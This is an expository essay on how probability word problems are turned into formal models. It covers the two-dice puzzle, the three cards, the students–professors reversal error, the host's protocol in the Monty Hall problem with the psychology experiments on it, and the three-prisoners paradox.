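# Modelling errors in probability puzzles: from the words of a problem to a formal model and back

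## How a word problem becomes a probability model

Probability puzzles are short word problems that ask how likely something is. A few are famous because many people, including university professors, answer them wrongly and then defend their answers. In the best known, Monty Hall, a contestant on a game show picks one of three doors and must decide whether to switch after the host opens another. Others concern families with two children, medical tests or envelopes of money. To solve any of these puzzles, a solver must first translate the story into a formal model, which lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability. A modelling error is a mistake in this translation. It can make the answer wrong even when the arithmetic is correct, because the model describes a slightly different story.

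### Two dice, two stories

Someone rolls two dice, and at least one shows a six. What is the probability that both do? Skeptic's *Dice, Mr. Smith, and Monty* describes friends at a puzzle night who disagree about this question. Half say 1/6, because one die has no effect on the other. The rest say 1/11, because two dice can show at least one six in eleven ways and only one of those is a double six. The article concludes that the question has no answer until someone explains how the six was discovered.

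In one puzzle, a blindfolded player rolls two dice beside a machine that dings if and only if at least one six comes up. The player keeps rolling until the machine dings. The natural model has 36 outcomes, one for each ordered pair of numbers from (1,1) to (6,6), each with probability 1/36. The set of all outcomes in a model is its sample space, and an event is a set of outcomes. The event "at least one six" contains the six pairs with a six on the first die and the six pairs with a six on the second. The pair (6,6) belongs to both groups, so the event has 11 outcomes.

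What the player wants is a conditional probability: the probability of A among the outcomes in which B holds, written P(A|B). The formula is

P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Let A be the event that both dice show six, and B the event that at least one does. Every outcome in A is also in B, so the probability of A given B is 1/36 divided by 11/36, which is 1/11.

In the other story, one die falls under the table, where the player can't see it, and the player sees the other land on the table and show a six. We can write each pair with the die on the table first and the die on the floor second. There are again 36 equally likely pairs, provided that a die's number doesn't affect whether it rolls off. Six of these pairs have a six on the table, and one of those also has a six on the floor, so the probability of two sixes is 1/6.

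"At least one die shows a six" is true in both stories, but the player learns it differently in each. Two more terms describe the difference. The report is the message, sight or action through which the solver learns something: a ding in one case, the sight of a six in the other. The protocol is the rule that fixes what the solver could have heard or seen, and with what probability in each case. The machine dings for all 11 pairs in the event. The player at the table sees a six for only 6 of them, because in the other 5 the only six is on the floor. Seeing a six therefore implies the event but is not equivalent to it.

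A solver can interpret the original question in two ways. On the event reading, the solver finds the probability given only that the stated fact is true, and the answer is 1/11. On the report reading, the solver finds the probability given that they learned the fact in a particular way, so the answer depends on the protocol. Under the machine's protocol, the two readings happen to give the same answer.

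The friends who argue from independence are right that the dice are independent in both stories. Independence means that the number on one particular die gives no information about the number on another particular die. The player at the table can point to the die that shows a six and ask about the other one. The blindfolded player can't, because the ding doesn't identify a particular die, so there is no specific "other die" to apply the argument to.

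### The odds form of Bayes's rule

Counting pairs works for dice but gets clumsy once a protocol involves choices or chance. The odds form of Bayes's rule handles those cases more easily. Odds are the ratio of the probability that a hypothesis is true to the probability that it is false, so odds of a:b correspond to a probability of a/(a+b). For example, odds of 1:10 correspond to a probability of 1/11.

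Let H be a hypothesis and R a report. The definition of conditional probability gives P(H|R) = P(H and R) / P(R). The same definition, read in the other direction, gives P(H and R) = P(H) × P(R|H). Putting these together,

P(H|R) = P(H) × P(R|H) / P(R).

An identical line holds for "not H". Dividing one line by the other cancels P(R), which is often the awkward quantity to work out, and leaves

P(H|R) / P(not H|R) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R|H) / P(R|not H)].

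The likelihood, P(R|H), is the probability of the report if the hypothesis is true. The odds after the report equal the odds before it times the ratio of the likelihoods. The protocol enters the formula only through the likelihoods, so the rule is useful for finding where two solvers disagree.

For the dice, H is "both show six". H is true for one of the 36 pairs, so its odds before any report are 1:35. The machine always dings at a double six, so the likelihood of a ding is 1 if H is true. It dings at ten of the other 35 pairs, so the likelihood is 10/35, or 2/7, if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 7/2, and 1/35 times 7/2 is 1/10. The odds after a ding are 1:10, and the probability of H is 1/11, as before.

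With one die on the floor, the player is again certain to see a six if both dice are sixes. Only five of the other 35 pairs have a six on the table, a likelihood of 1/7. The likelihood ratio is now 7, so the odds of a double six are 7/35, or 1:5, and the probability is 1/6. This ratio is twice the ratio for the ding because the machine dings for every lone six, but the player has only an even chance of seeing it.

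Other protocols give other answers. Suppose a friend looks at both dice, always says "at least one shows a six" when both do, and says it with probability p when exactly one does. Given that the friend says this, the probability of a double six is 1/(1 + 10p). If p is 1, the friend behaves like the machine and the answer is 1/11. If p is 1/2, the answer is 1/6, as with the die on the table. If p is 1/10, the answer is 1/2, and if p is 0, a double six is certain. Every number from 1/11 to 1 is therefore the right answer under some protocol. The answer can also fall below 1/11 if the friend sometimes keeps quiet about a double six.

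### Three stages of solving

Solving a probability word problem has three stages. Modelling turns the words into a formal model. Calculation then turns the model into a number, and translating back turns that number into a statement about the situation in the problem. The statistician Richard Gill describes the same sequence in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (2010), where he compares mathematical modelling to building a bridge from words to mathematics and back.

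Calculation is the easy part of the dice problem. The solver counts some pairs and divides one by the result, and can find a mistake, such as counting (6,6) twice, by drawing a six-by-six grid. Neither half of the puzzle night made such a mistake. Someone who answers 1/11 can agree that a six on the table has something other than a six beneath it five-sixths of the time, and someone who answers 1/6 can agree that a double six is one of the eleven pairs containing a six. They disagree because they assumed different protocols for a story that specified none, and checking the arithmetic won't show which protocol the questioner meant.

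Errors can also occur when translating the result back into words. The result 1/11 means that, over many dings, about one in eleven comes with a double six. Among all rolls, most of which produce no ding, the rate is one in 36. It is also wrong to say that "the other die" has a 1/11 chance of being a six, because that phrase assumes a particular die has been singled out, and the ding doesn't single one out.

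### When the words do fix the protocol

An older puzzle about three cards suggests that clearer wording would not prevent every error. One card is blue on both sides, one is green on both sides, and one is blue on one side and green on the other. Someone draws a card from a hat without looking and lays it on the table, where it shows blue. What is the probability that the hidden side is also blue? Most people immediately answer 1/2, the psychologist Ruma Falk reports in *Conditional Probabilities* (1986). They rule out the double-green card and treat the remaining two as equally likely.

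The correct answer is 2/3. The sample space consists of the six faces, each equally likely to land upward. Three of these are blue, and two of those three have blue on the other side. In odds form, the double-blue card and the mixed card start at 1:1. Blue is certain to show if the card is double blue and has a probability of 1/2 if the card is mixed, so the odds become 2:1 in favor of the double-blue card.

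The story in this puzzle gives the whole procedure, yet people still condition on the wrong thing. According to Falk, they replace the report ("a blue face is up") with something it implies ("the double-green card is out"). The inference is valid, but it discards part of what they saw. The answer 1/2 would be right if somebody had looked at both sides of the card and announced only that it was not double green. Falk gives a real-life example with the same structure. A woman is expecting twins, and Falk takes two boys, two girls and one of each to be equally probable beforehand. A chromosome test on one twin, picked at random, shows a boy. That result is twice as likely if both twins are boys as if there is one of each, so the probability of two boys is 2/3, not 1/2.

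Falk's students also made an error that comes from reading "given" as if it meant "after". An urn holds two white balls and two black ones, and somebody draws two without putting the first back. Students readily see that if the first ball was white, the second is white with probability 1/3. Falk then asked for the probability that the *first* ball was white, given that the second was. Some students called the question meaningless. Most of those who did answer said 1/2, reasoning that the second draw came later and could not affect the first.

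The right answer is again 1/3. If the second ball is white, the first must have been one of the other three balls, one white and two black. Falk's reply to the students was that the second draw does not affect the first ball, but it does affect what we know about it. A conditional probability describes what someone with certain information should expect, and that information can concern a later event. The students who said 1/2 gave the correct probability for the first ball before anyone had drawn from the urn.

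### Students and professors

Translation errors also occur outside probability. One of the best-studied examples comes from school algebra, in a problem that involves no chance and has only one sensible reading. Around 1980, the education researchers John Clement, Jack Lochhead and George Monk asked university students to write an equation for the sentence "There are six times as many students as professors at this university," using S for the number of students and P for the number of professors.

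The answer is S = 6P. About 60% of first-year engineering students got it right, according to Torigoe (2011), *How numbers help students solve physics problems*. The most common mistake was to write 6S = P, which means there are six professors for every student. This mistake, now called the reversal error, made up 68% of the wrong answers in the 1981 paper by Clement, Lochhead and Monk. Wrong answers caused by random carelessness would vary more.

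One explanation is that students copy the order of the words, so "six times as many students" becomes 6S, "as" becomes the equals sign, and "professors" becomes P. Copying would give the correct equation if the sentence read "the number of students is six times the number of professors", so rewording the problem this way tests the explanation. *Student facility with ratio and proportion* (2015) notes that some students reverse the equation whatever the sentence structure, so copying accounts for only part of the error. A student interviewed for that study understood the facts but defended 6S = P by saying "if you have one professor then there are six students". Read that way, 6S is a label for a group of six students, and the equals sign means "go together with". As an equation between numbers, however, 6S = P describes a university with six times as many professors as students.

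The difficulty eases when the task forces the letters to stand for numbers. Torigoe describes an experiment by Soloway, Lochhead and Clement in which half of a class of 100 wrote an equation for a problem and the other half wrote a short computer program for a problem of the same type. The half that wrote programs did better by 24 percentage points. A program has to take in one number and compute another from it, which makes it hard to read 6S as six people. Many of the students who make the error also don't seem to hold a firm misconception. *Student facility with ratio and proportion* cites work in which repeated practice improved the results even though nobody told the students whether they were right.

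Researchers can also test how students translate mathematics back into words. In *The Students–Professors Problem*, a study of Danish upper secondary students, 296 students translated words into mathematics and 658 translated mathematics into words. The study found the reversal error again, along with kinds of error that earlier research had not described.

The algebra problem shows that people who understand a situation and can do the sums may still fail to express it in algebra. It can't show how often people make similar errors in probability, where a solver must also work out what was reported and which protocol produced the report.

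### Two claims to test

The famous puzzles can be used to test the claim that wrong answers often fit a different question, as 1/2 does in the card puzzle. The example of the friend with the adjustable p shows that nearly any number is the right answer under some protocol, so finding a question that a wrong answer fits is not enough. There must also be evidence that solvers had that question in mind, for instance that their answers change when the problem is reworded to rule it out.

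The other claim is that modelling is the hard part. If so, people who are given a finished model should mostly calculate the answer correctly, and spelling out the protocol should remove many of the errors. Vague wording can't explain errors that remain when the protocol is fully stated. The solver may still have built the wrong model from clear words, as most people do with the three cards, or may have miscalculated.

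## Monty Hall and the rules the host follows

Unlike the three-card puzzle, the famous wording of the Monty Hall problem leaves out some of the rules the host follows, so people who give the "wrong" answer may only be assuming different rules. Researchers have tested this by telling people exactly what the host will do.

### Two letters and a magazine column

A contestant on a game show faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and a goat behind each of the others. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. The standard answer is that switching doubles the chance of winning, from 1/3 to 2/3. Most people say that switching makes no difference, because two doors remain and they think the car is equally likely to be behind either.

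A similar puzzle about three prisoners is older, but the game-show version comes from the biostatistician Steve Selvin, who sent it to *The American Statistician* in February 1975. His contestant chose among three boxes, one of which held the keys to a car. Selvin's solution listed nine equally likely combinations of where the keys are and which box the contestant picks, and switching wins in six of them. Several readers wrote in to say it was wrong.

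In a second letter that August, *On the Monty Hall Problem*, Selvin (1975) stated the assumptions behind his answer. Monty Hall, the host of the television show *Let's Make a Deal*, knows which box holds the keys, and he chooses at random when he can open either of two boxes without exposing them. Selvin then calculated the conditional probability given the box the contestant picked and the box Hall opened, and again got 2/3. The earlier nine-case solution did not use the assumption that Hall chooses at random. Gill notes that Selvin didn't remark on the difference between the two calculations, which later became the subject of a long dispute.

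Hall wrote to Selvin and agreed that the contestant's chance stays at one in three after a box turns out to be empty, but he objected that on the real show the contestant could not exchange boxes at that point.

The puzzle became famous in September 1990 through Marilyn vos Savant's column in *Parade* magazine, after a reader, Craig Whitaker, sent it in. *The Monty Hall Problem* (Gill, 2011) reproduces Whitaker's own wording, which came to light only in 2010. His letter was about the host's protocol. He had worked out two situations, depending on whether Monty knows what is behind the doors, and found that switching helps in only one of them. Vos Savant rewrote the letter as a story in which the host knows where the car is, and she advised switching, but the story did not specify whether he always opens a door and always offers the switch.

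About 10,000 letters followed, nearly 1,000 of them from people with PhDs. By vos Savant's count, 92% of the letters from the public and 65% of those from universities disagreed with her. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor at George Mason University, wrote that revealing a losing door raises the probability of each remaining choice to 1/2, because there is no reason for either to be more likely. Vos Savant then asked school classes to play the game and record the results, after which most of her correspondents agreed with her. Tierney (1991) reported Sachs's apology in *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, on the front page of *The New York Times*.

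### The chance that switching wins

Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the car is equally likely to be behind each door. The host must open a door other than the contestant's that does not hide the car, and must then offer the switch. These rules determine which door he opens unless the car is behind door 1, in which case he can open either door 2 or door 3. Let q be the probability that he opens door 3 in that case.

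The report is "the host opens door 3 and shows a goat". Its likelihood is q if the car is behind door 1. If the car is behind door 2, the likelihood is 1, because door 3 is the only door the host may open. If the car is behind door 3, it is 0. The odds on the three doors begin at 1:1:1, so after the report they are q:1:0. Switching to door 2 therefore wins with probability

1 / (1 + q).

If the host tosses a coin when he has a choice, q is 1/2 and switching wins with probability 2/3. The chance that the car is behind door 1 stays at 1/3 because the host opens door 3 half the time whether or not the car is behind door 1. When it isn't, the car is equally likely to be behind door 2 or door 3, and he opens the other one.

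If q is 0, the host opens door 2 whenever he can. A contestant who knows this and sees door 3 open can be certain that the car is behind door 2.

If q is 1, the host opens door 3 in every game where the car is not behind it. The contestant then learns from the open door only that the car is not there, so switching wins with probability 1/2. The event reading, in which the solver uses only the fact that the car is not behind door 3, gives 1/2 for every value of q, but the report reading does so only when q is 1.

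Contestants who always switch still win the car two times in three against such a host. He opens door 3 in two games out of three, and switching then wins half the time. In the other third, he opens door 2 because the car is behind door 3, so switching always wins. The overall rate is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. It is the same for every other value of q, because a contestant who always switches loses only when the first pick was right.

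### Hosts who follow other rules

The formula 1/(1+q) holds only if the host always makes the offer. To drop that assumption, let r be the probability that, after a right pick, the host opens another door to show a goat and offers the switch. Let w be the same probability after a wrong pick. The odds that the first pick is wrong are 2:1 at the start and 2w:r after the offer, so switching wins with probability 2w/(2w + r) if the host has no favorite door.

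| The host's rule | r (offer after a right pick) | w (offer after a wrong pick) | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows a goat and offers the switch | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Opens one of the other two doors blindly, and a goat appears | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Makes the offer only to players who hold the car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens a door for 25% of right picks and 75% of wrong ones | 1/4 | 3/4 | 6/7 |
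| Opens a door for 75% of right picks and 25% of wrong ones | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Makes the offer only after a wrong pick | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The blind host is the hardest to accept, because the contestant sees the same thing as with the standard host. Pawitan (2020), in *Likelihood-Based Solution to the Monty Hall Puzzle and a Related 3-Prisoner Paradox*, describes a forgetful host who opens one of the other two doors at random and cancels the game if the car appears. In six typical games, the car is behind the contestant's door in two, the host reveals it in two, and it is behind the remaining door in two, so switching wins two of the four games that go ahead. A blind host always shows a goat if the first pick was right but only half the time if it was wrong, whereas the standard host shows a goat either way. A goat from the blind host is therefore evidence that the first pick was right.

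When the host opens a door for 75% of wrong picks and 25% of right ones, the offer to switch is evidence that the player picked wrong. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the odds in favour of switching from 2:1 to 6:1. Switching is the better choice as long as the host makes the offer less than twice as often to players who hold the car as to players who don't. A host reaches this threshold exactly if he plays by the standard rules in half of his shows and makes the offer only to players who hold the car in the other half. He then makes the offer to every player who holds the car and to half of those who don't, so switching and staying are equally likely to win.

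Hall demonstrated the worst case to the reporter John Tierney in July 1991 at his home in Beverly Hills, using three cardboard doors and small props for the car and goats. Tierney won four cars in ten rounds by staying and eight in ten by switching. Hall then reread vos Savant's column and noticed that its rules did not require the host to offer a switch. In the next round he opened Tierney's door at once and gave him the goat. In the round after that he showed a goat behind door 3 and offered Tierney up to $5,000 not to switch. Tierney switched anyway and lost. Hall won the next eight rounds by opening Tierney's door whenever the pick was wrong and offering the switch whenever it was right.

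Tierney also asked experts about the gap in the wording. Martin Gardner, who had published the prisoners' version, said that the problem is not well formed unless the host must always open an empty door and offer the switch. The statistician Persi Diaconis said that, strictly, nobody can answer it without knowing the host's motives. Vos Savant conceded the ambiguity but said her critics had never raised it because they "never got beyond their first mistaken impression".

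Accounts of how the real show worked differ. Hall told Selvin in 1975 that contestants couldn't exchange boxes, while Tierney's article says Hall could offer a switch but usually didn't. The economist Peter Mueser and the sociologist Donald Granberg watched a dozen tapes of the show, and report in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited* (1999) that Hall gave contestants the chance to switch on some occasions and not on others. A viewer who had learned the game from television would have had good reason to distrust the offer.

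Clive Rix of the University of Leicester uses this point against the textbook answer in *Don't Switch! Why Mathematicians' Answer to the Monty Hall Problem is Wrong* (2015). Rix accepts the mathematics but doubts the assumptions that the host never opens the contestant's own door and never reveals the car. A host who is running out of time, or who has given away too many cars that week, might do either. In *The Monty Hall problem*, the economist John Kay recalls thinking at first that no plausible account of the host would favor staying, then becoming less sure after readers of a newspaper column sent in examples.

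### An overall chance, a conditional chance or an action

Even people who agree on the host's rules disagree about what the puzzle asks for. Gill sorts the mathematics into four propositions, assuming in all of them that the host opens a different door, shows a goat and offers the switch.

1. If the contestant's first pick has a 1/3 chance of being right, always switching wins with probability 2/3.
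2. If the car is equally likely to be behind each door, switching wins with probability at least 1/2, whichever door the contestant picked and whichever the host opened. No strategy therefore does better overall than always switching.
3. If, in addition, the host is equally likely to open either door when he has a choice, switching wins with probability exactly 2/3, again whichever doors are involved.
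4. If the host and the contestant play against each other, the contestant's best strategy is to pick a door at random and then switch. The host's best strategy is to hide the car at random and to choose at random between doors when he can. The contestant then wins with probability 2/3.

The first proposition is vos Savant's solution, that switching wins exactly when staying loses. It concerns an overall probability, the success rate of a policy across all games. One can defend stopping there, because the contestant wants to know whether to switch, and by the second proposition no strategy that uses the door numbers would win more often overall. A contestant who knows nothing about the host's habits can go further. For this contestant the door numbers are only labels, so the chance of winning by switching must be the same whichever door the host opens. These chances average 2/3, so each is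 2/3. Gill learned this symmetry argument from the mathematician Boris Tsirelson on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where editors have argued about the puzzle for years.

J. P. Morgan, N. R. Chaganty, R. C. Dahiya and M. J. Doviak took the opposite view in *The American Statistician* in 1991. They rebuked vos Savant for not calculating a conditional probability, given the door the contestant picked and the door the host opened. The contestant has already seen door 3 open, but the overall rate of 2/3 also includes games in which the host opened door 2. If the host is known to open door 3 whenever he can, a contestant who sees door 3 open has a 1/2 chance of winning by switching, not 2/3. The four statisticians assumed only that the car is equally likely to be behind each door, so they arrived at 1/(1+q), which ranges from 1/2 to 1.

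Supporters of the conditional solution also have a fair complaint about popular explanations. Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong* compares switching to swapping one door for two. It argues that seeing the goat changes nothing, because the contestant already knew that at least one of those two doors hid a goat. But the contestant also knows this when a blind host happens to reveal a goat, and there the answer is 1/2. The explanation needs the further premise that the host was bound to show a goat and that his choice of door gives no information about where the car is. Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, criticise a group of short, intuitive arguments that reach the correct answer by bad reasoning.

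The 1991 paper contained a mistake that went unnoticed until two Wikipedia editors, Hogbin and Nijdam, pointed it out in 2010. It concerns a contestant who knows nothing about q, the probability that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind the contestant's own door, and who treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For this contestant, switching wins with probability exactly 2/3. Door 3 opens in a fraction (1+q)/3 of games, so seeing it open makes higher values of q more likely, and the chance of winning by switching, 1/(1+q), has to be averaged with those weights. The mistake was to average it evenly over q, which gives the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Symmetry also leads to 2/3, because a contestant who is equally ignorant about both doors should regard the host as equally likely to open either. Morgan and colleagues acknowledged the error.

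Gill thinks both camps are arguing about the wrong thing, because vos Savant's question is about what the contestant should do, not about a probability. Gill calls the textbook treatment "solution driven science" because teachers who want an exercise in conditional probability add whatever assumptions the method needs. Ignorance can justify assuming equal chances if probability measures personal uncertainty, but not if it is a long-run frequency, since nobody has recorded where the producers put the car or which door the host prefers. The game-theoretic answer requires no such knowledge. The contestant rolls a die at home to choose the first door, and then switches. The random pick makes the first proposition true however the producers hide the car, so the contestant wins with probability 2/3.

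This advice changes the story too. In vos Savant's version the contestant is already on stage and has picked a door, perhaps a lucky number that the producers could have predicted. The game-theoretic answer also depends on the rule that the host must offer the switch. Mueser and Granberg analysed the game in which he may choose not to. A host who wants to keep the car can then make the offer mainly to contestants who have picked it, so a contestant with no other information should stay. That contestant can guarantee at most the original 1/3 chance of winning.

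Coutinho, Massad and Oliveira (2019), in *Monty Hall Problem Revisited Once More*, attribute part of the dispute to when the contestant decides. The mathematician Leonard Gillman had distinguished a game in which the contestant decides after the door opens from one in which the contestant must decide beforehand. The host's habits affect the chance of winning by switching in the first game, but the contestant can't use them in the second. Gillman believed that vos Savant had solved the second game. Coutinho and colleagues find that unfair, since her columns suggest that she had an unbiased host in mind, and with that host switching wins with probability 2/3 in both games.

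The value of q matters much less to the contestant than the attention it has received suggests. If the host must offer the switch, switching is never a mistake, whatever the value of q. If he can choose when to offer it, the chance that switching wins can be anything from 0 to 1.

### Stating the rules in full

The answer 1/2 is correct for a blind host, and staying is correct against a hostile one. If solvers have one of these hosts in mind, a full statement of the standard rules should change their answers.

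Granberg and Thad Brown had already found in 1995 that only 13% of 228 people chose to switch. It made no difference whether the problem mentioned that the host knew where the car was. People who could win money for a correct answer switched about as rarely as people who couldn't.

Mueser and Granberg then varied the host's protocol in questionnaires given to 328 undergraduates, each of whom saw one of three basic versions. In the fully specified version, the host announces before the contestant picks that he will open one of the other doors to reveal a goat and then allow a final choice. In the ambiguous version, which is close to vos Savant's wording, the host simply does this once. In the random version, he announces that he will open one of the three doors at random, and door 3 happens to show a goat. A student who reasoned correctly from the stated rules would switch in the fully specified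 version and be indifferent in the random one.

On the first problem they saw, 19% of the students switched under the fully specified rules, 11% under the ambiguous rules and 18% with the random host. These differences could be due to chance. About 80% of students gave each of the two remaining doors a probability of 1/2. Under the fully specified rules, fewer than 2% gave the correct probability of winning by switching, which is 2/3.

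The experiment was too small to exclude a modest benefit from clearer rules, and the students played for no money and got no feedback. But if most of them had been solving a different game because they were unsure how the host behaved, clearer rules should have caused a large shift, which would have been hard to miss. In 2015 Rix suspected that fewer people would go wrong if they heard all the assumptions first, but Mueser and Granberg's result counts against this. So do the letters to vos Savant. Mueser and Granberg read more than 1,000 of them and found very few whose writers fully recognised the role of the host's protocol.

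There is a little more support for the hostile-host explanation. In later problems the researchers told students that the host wanted them to win, or wanted them to lose. This information is irrelevant under the fully specified and random rules, and it made no substantial difference there. Under the ambiguous rules, 30% switched when the host was friendly and 11% when he was hostile. The researchers suggest that, whatever the version, about 70% of students stay and 10% switch. The remaining 20% switch when the rules are fixed or the host is friendly, and stay when the host is hostile and the rules leave him a choice. Staying is then a reasonable answer, but to a different problem from the standard one. However, students had to be told the host's motives first, and few mentioned motives when explaining their answer to the first problem.

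Between 75% and 90% of the students wrote that the car was behind one of two doors, so the chances were equal. Of those who gave a reason for staying, up to half wrote something like "My first choice is usually right". Most students who gave equal chances still stayed, which that belief can't explain by itself, since it would make them indifferent between staying and switching. Some of them compared the problem to changing an answer in a multiple-choice exam.

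These explanations match the event reading. Like most people who face the three cards, the students kept only what the report implied, that the car isn't behind door 3, and divided the probability evenly between the other two doors. Their answer would be right for a viewer who turns on the television late, sees two closed doors and picks one without knowing which the contestant chose. *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* (2003) describes an experiment that varied the numbers of doors and prizes. Participants' probabilities followed a similar rule, with the number of prizes divided by the number of unopened doors.

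Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, describes an error that can occur even when people have the right protocol in mind. They realise that the evidence is more likely under one hypothesis than another, but they don't raise their probability for the first. In Monty Hall, someone could agree that the host is certain to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, and only half as likely to open it if the car is behind door 1, and still answer 1/2. Clearer wording about the host would not help, because this person already understands the host's behaviour but fails to use it.

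### Getting people to switch

Some ways of presenting the problem help people solve it. In *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem* (2003), Krauss and Wang combined four changes. They asked people to take the host's point of view, consider every possible place for the car, and count cases instead of estimating probabilities. They also wrote that the host opened "a" door without giving its number, which turns the conditional question into the overall one. According to *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang* (Kemmann, 2024), 38% of the 34 German university students who saw the revised version in the original study both chose to switch and derived the 2/3 correctly, compared with 3% of a control group of 67.

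Kemmann repeated the experiment online with 100 people and kept the 75 who had not met the puzzle before and had worked alone. The revised version again produced more correct justifications, but the effect was about half as large on a standard measure and only just reached statistical significance. Wilcox's 2018 attempt had 19 usable participants, none of whom justified the answer correctly. The changes probably help, but how much is uncertain, and most people in the original experiment failed even with all four changes.

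The psychologists Bruce Burns and Mareike Wieth attributed the difficulty to the causal structure of the game. The car's position and the contestant's pick are independent, but together they determine which door the host can open. Once the host has opened a door, knowing about one cause gives information about the other. Similarly, if a lawn is wet, knowing whether it rained gives information about whether the sprinkler ran. Burns and Wieth (2004), in *The collider principle in causal reasoning*, report four experiments in which people did better when the story involved a competition. Training in the collider principle also carried over to the standard puzzle. In one version, 51% saw that switching was better, but most participants still gave the chance of winning as 50%.

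A tennis story has the same structure as the Monty Hall problem. One of three players is a professional who always beats the other two, and the other two are evenly matched. A spectator bets blindly on player A, and then B beats C. B was certain to win that match if B is the professional, and had an even chance if A is, so the odds are 2:1 that the professional is B rather than A. In *Josh Miller's alternative, more intuitive, formulation of Monty Hall problem* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman separates the ambiguity of the original wording from the strangeness of the answer, which remains even when the wording is clear. The tennis version is meant to make the answer less strange, but Gelman suspected that people would switch to B for a poor reason, treating one win as near proof that B is the professional.

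People also switch more often as they play the game repeatedly. In Granberg and Brown's experiment the rate of switching rose from 12% to 55% over 50 rounds, still far short of the best policy of switching every time. The social psychologist John Petrocelli told Scientific American that people learn slowly because switching and losing hurts more than staying and losing, which distorts their memory of how often each choice won. *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* reports that practice with a card version led people to switch in the Monty Hall problem without improving their understanding of the probabilities.

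Pigeons do better at this task. In 2010, Walter Herbranson and Julia Schroeder trained pigeons on a version of the game in which the birds played repeated rounds and saw the results. The birds' early choices varied, as Gill describes, but they learned to play the winning strategy. They could learn from the rewards alone that switching won more often, without modelling the host. People can learn this way too. In a computer version with three or eight doors, humans, capuchin monkeys and rhesus monkeys all quickly learned to switch consistently. When the researchers then gave the human players the puzzle in words, the players went back to staying with their first door.

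## The three prisoners and what the guard's answer reveals

The three-prisoners puzzle, which Martin Gardner published in *Scientific American* in 1959, has the same mathematics as the Monty Hall problem, with freedom in place of the car. Instead of choosing a door, a prisoner hears a piece of news and must judge how much it should raise his hopes of going free. To solve the puzzle, one must work out when it is enough to condition on a fact alone and when the model must also include how the prisoner learned it.

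Three men, A, B and C, are in jail. One will go free and the other two will die, and each is equally likely to go free. The guard knows who will go free but may not tell any prisoner his own fate. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. A argues that at least one of them must die, so the name can't tell him anything about himself. The guard accepts this and answers "B". A is delighted because only he and C are left, so he thinks his chance of going free has risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

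### Conditioning on the fact and on the answer

A's calculation uses three equally likely outcomes, one for each man who might go free. The event "B will die" contains two of them, so its probability is 2/3. A goes free in one of the two, so

P(A goes free | B will die) = (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2.

The division is correct and gives the answer on the event reading. But A learned more than that B will die. He asked for one of two names, and the guard said B. Suppose the guard always tells the truth and tosses a coin when both B and C will die. The likelihood of his answer is then 1/2 if A goes free, 0 if B does, and 1 if C does, because in that last case B is the only name he can give. The odds on the three men going free start at 1:1:1 and become 1/2:0:1. A's chance is 1/3, the same as before he asked, and C's is 2/3.

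Neufeld and Finnestad (2021), in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*, attribute the difference to one likelihood. A's calculation uses 1, because B is certain to die if A goes free, but the correct value is 1/2, because the guard would then toss a coin to decide whom to name. They explain that the computer scientist Judea Pearl avoids this error by giving the model a separate variable for what the guard reports.

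The coin is an assumption that the story usually leaves out. Let q be the probability that the guard names B when A is the man who will go free. After the guard says B, the odds are q:0:1 and A's chance is

q / (1 + q).

A's chance of going free after hearing "B", q/(1+q), and the chance that switching wins on the game show, 1/(1+q), add up to 1. A's answer of 1/2 is correct only if q is 1. If q is 0, hearing "B" means that he will die, and for any q below 1/2 it lowers his chance of going free. *Unpredictability, Probability Updating and the Three Prisoners Paradox* (Loschi, Iglesias and Wechsler, 2006) derives the same formula as 3p/(3p+1), where p is the probability that A goes free and the guard names B.

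Pawitan supposes that C also asks the guard to name one of A and B who will die, and also hears "B". A now gives C a 2/3 chance of going free, while C gives A a 2/3 chance, so each would like to swap fates with the other, though they can't both gain. If A goes free, the guard had to say B to C and chose B for A by a coin toss. If C goes free, the guard had to say B to A and chose B for C by a coin toss. The two answers together have likelihood 1/2 in either case, so someone who knows both would give A and C equal chances. Each prisoner's 2/3 is correct given the one answer he has heard. If each knows that the other has asked, they couldn't agree to swap. C would refuse if the guard had told him that A would die, so if C is willing, A can infer that C also heard "B" and that swapping wouldn't improve his chances.

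### Why the argument by cases fails

A's chance is 1/3 before he asks the guard anything, but he can make his mistake look like a proof that it is 1/2. The guard will say either B or C. If the guard says B, A takes his own chance to be 1/2, and the same reasoning gives 1/2 if the guard says C. A concludes that since his chance will be 1/2 whatever the guard says, it must be 1/2 already.

Probabilities can be averaged over cases when the cases don't overlap and one of them must hold. The overall chance is then the average of the chances in the separate cases, each weighted by the probability of that case. The guard's two possible answers meet this requirement, so

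P(A goes free) = P(A goes free | says B) × P(says B) + P(A goes free | says C) × P(says C).

A's chance before the guard answers is 1/3, and this is the average of his chances after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. If one answer raises his chance, the other must therefore lower it. Suppose the guard says "B" with probability q when he could name either B or C. The answer "B" then has probability (1+q)/3 and leaves A with a chance of q/(1+q), while the answer "C" has probability (2−q)/3 and leaves him with (1−q)/(2−q). Multiplying each answer's probability by A's chance after it gives q/3 and (1−q)/3, which add up to 1/3 for any q. Shimojo and Ichikawa (1989), in *Intuitive reasoning about probability*, suggest that this theorem may help people give up the belief that removing a rival can never lower A's chance.

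A's figure of 1/2 comes from a different pair of cases, "B will die" and "C will die", which overlap because both are true if A goes free. Each has probability 2/3, so the weights add up to 4/3. The weighted sum is 2/3, twice the true value, because it counts twice the outcome in which A goes free. A has taken the probabilities from these overlapping events and applied them to the guard's answers, which don't overlap.

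The mistake is easy to miss because overlapping cases don't invalidate an argument in ordinary logic. If a conclusion follows from B's death and also from C's death, and at least one of them will die, then the conclusion holds even if both die.

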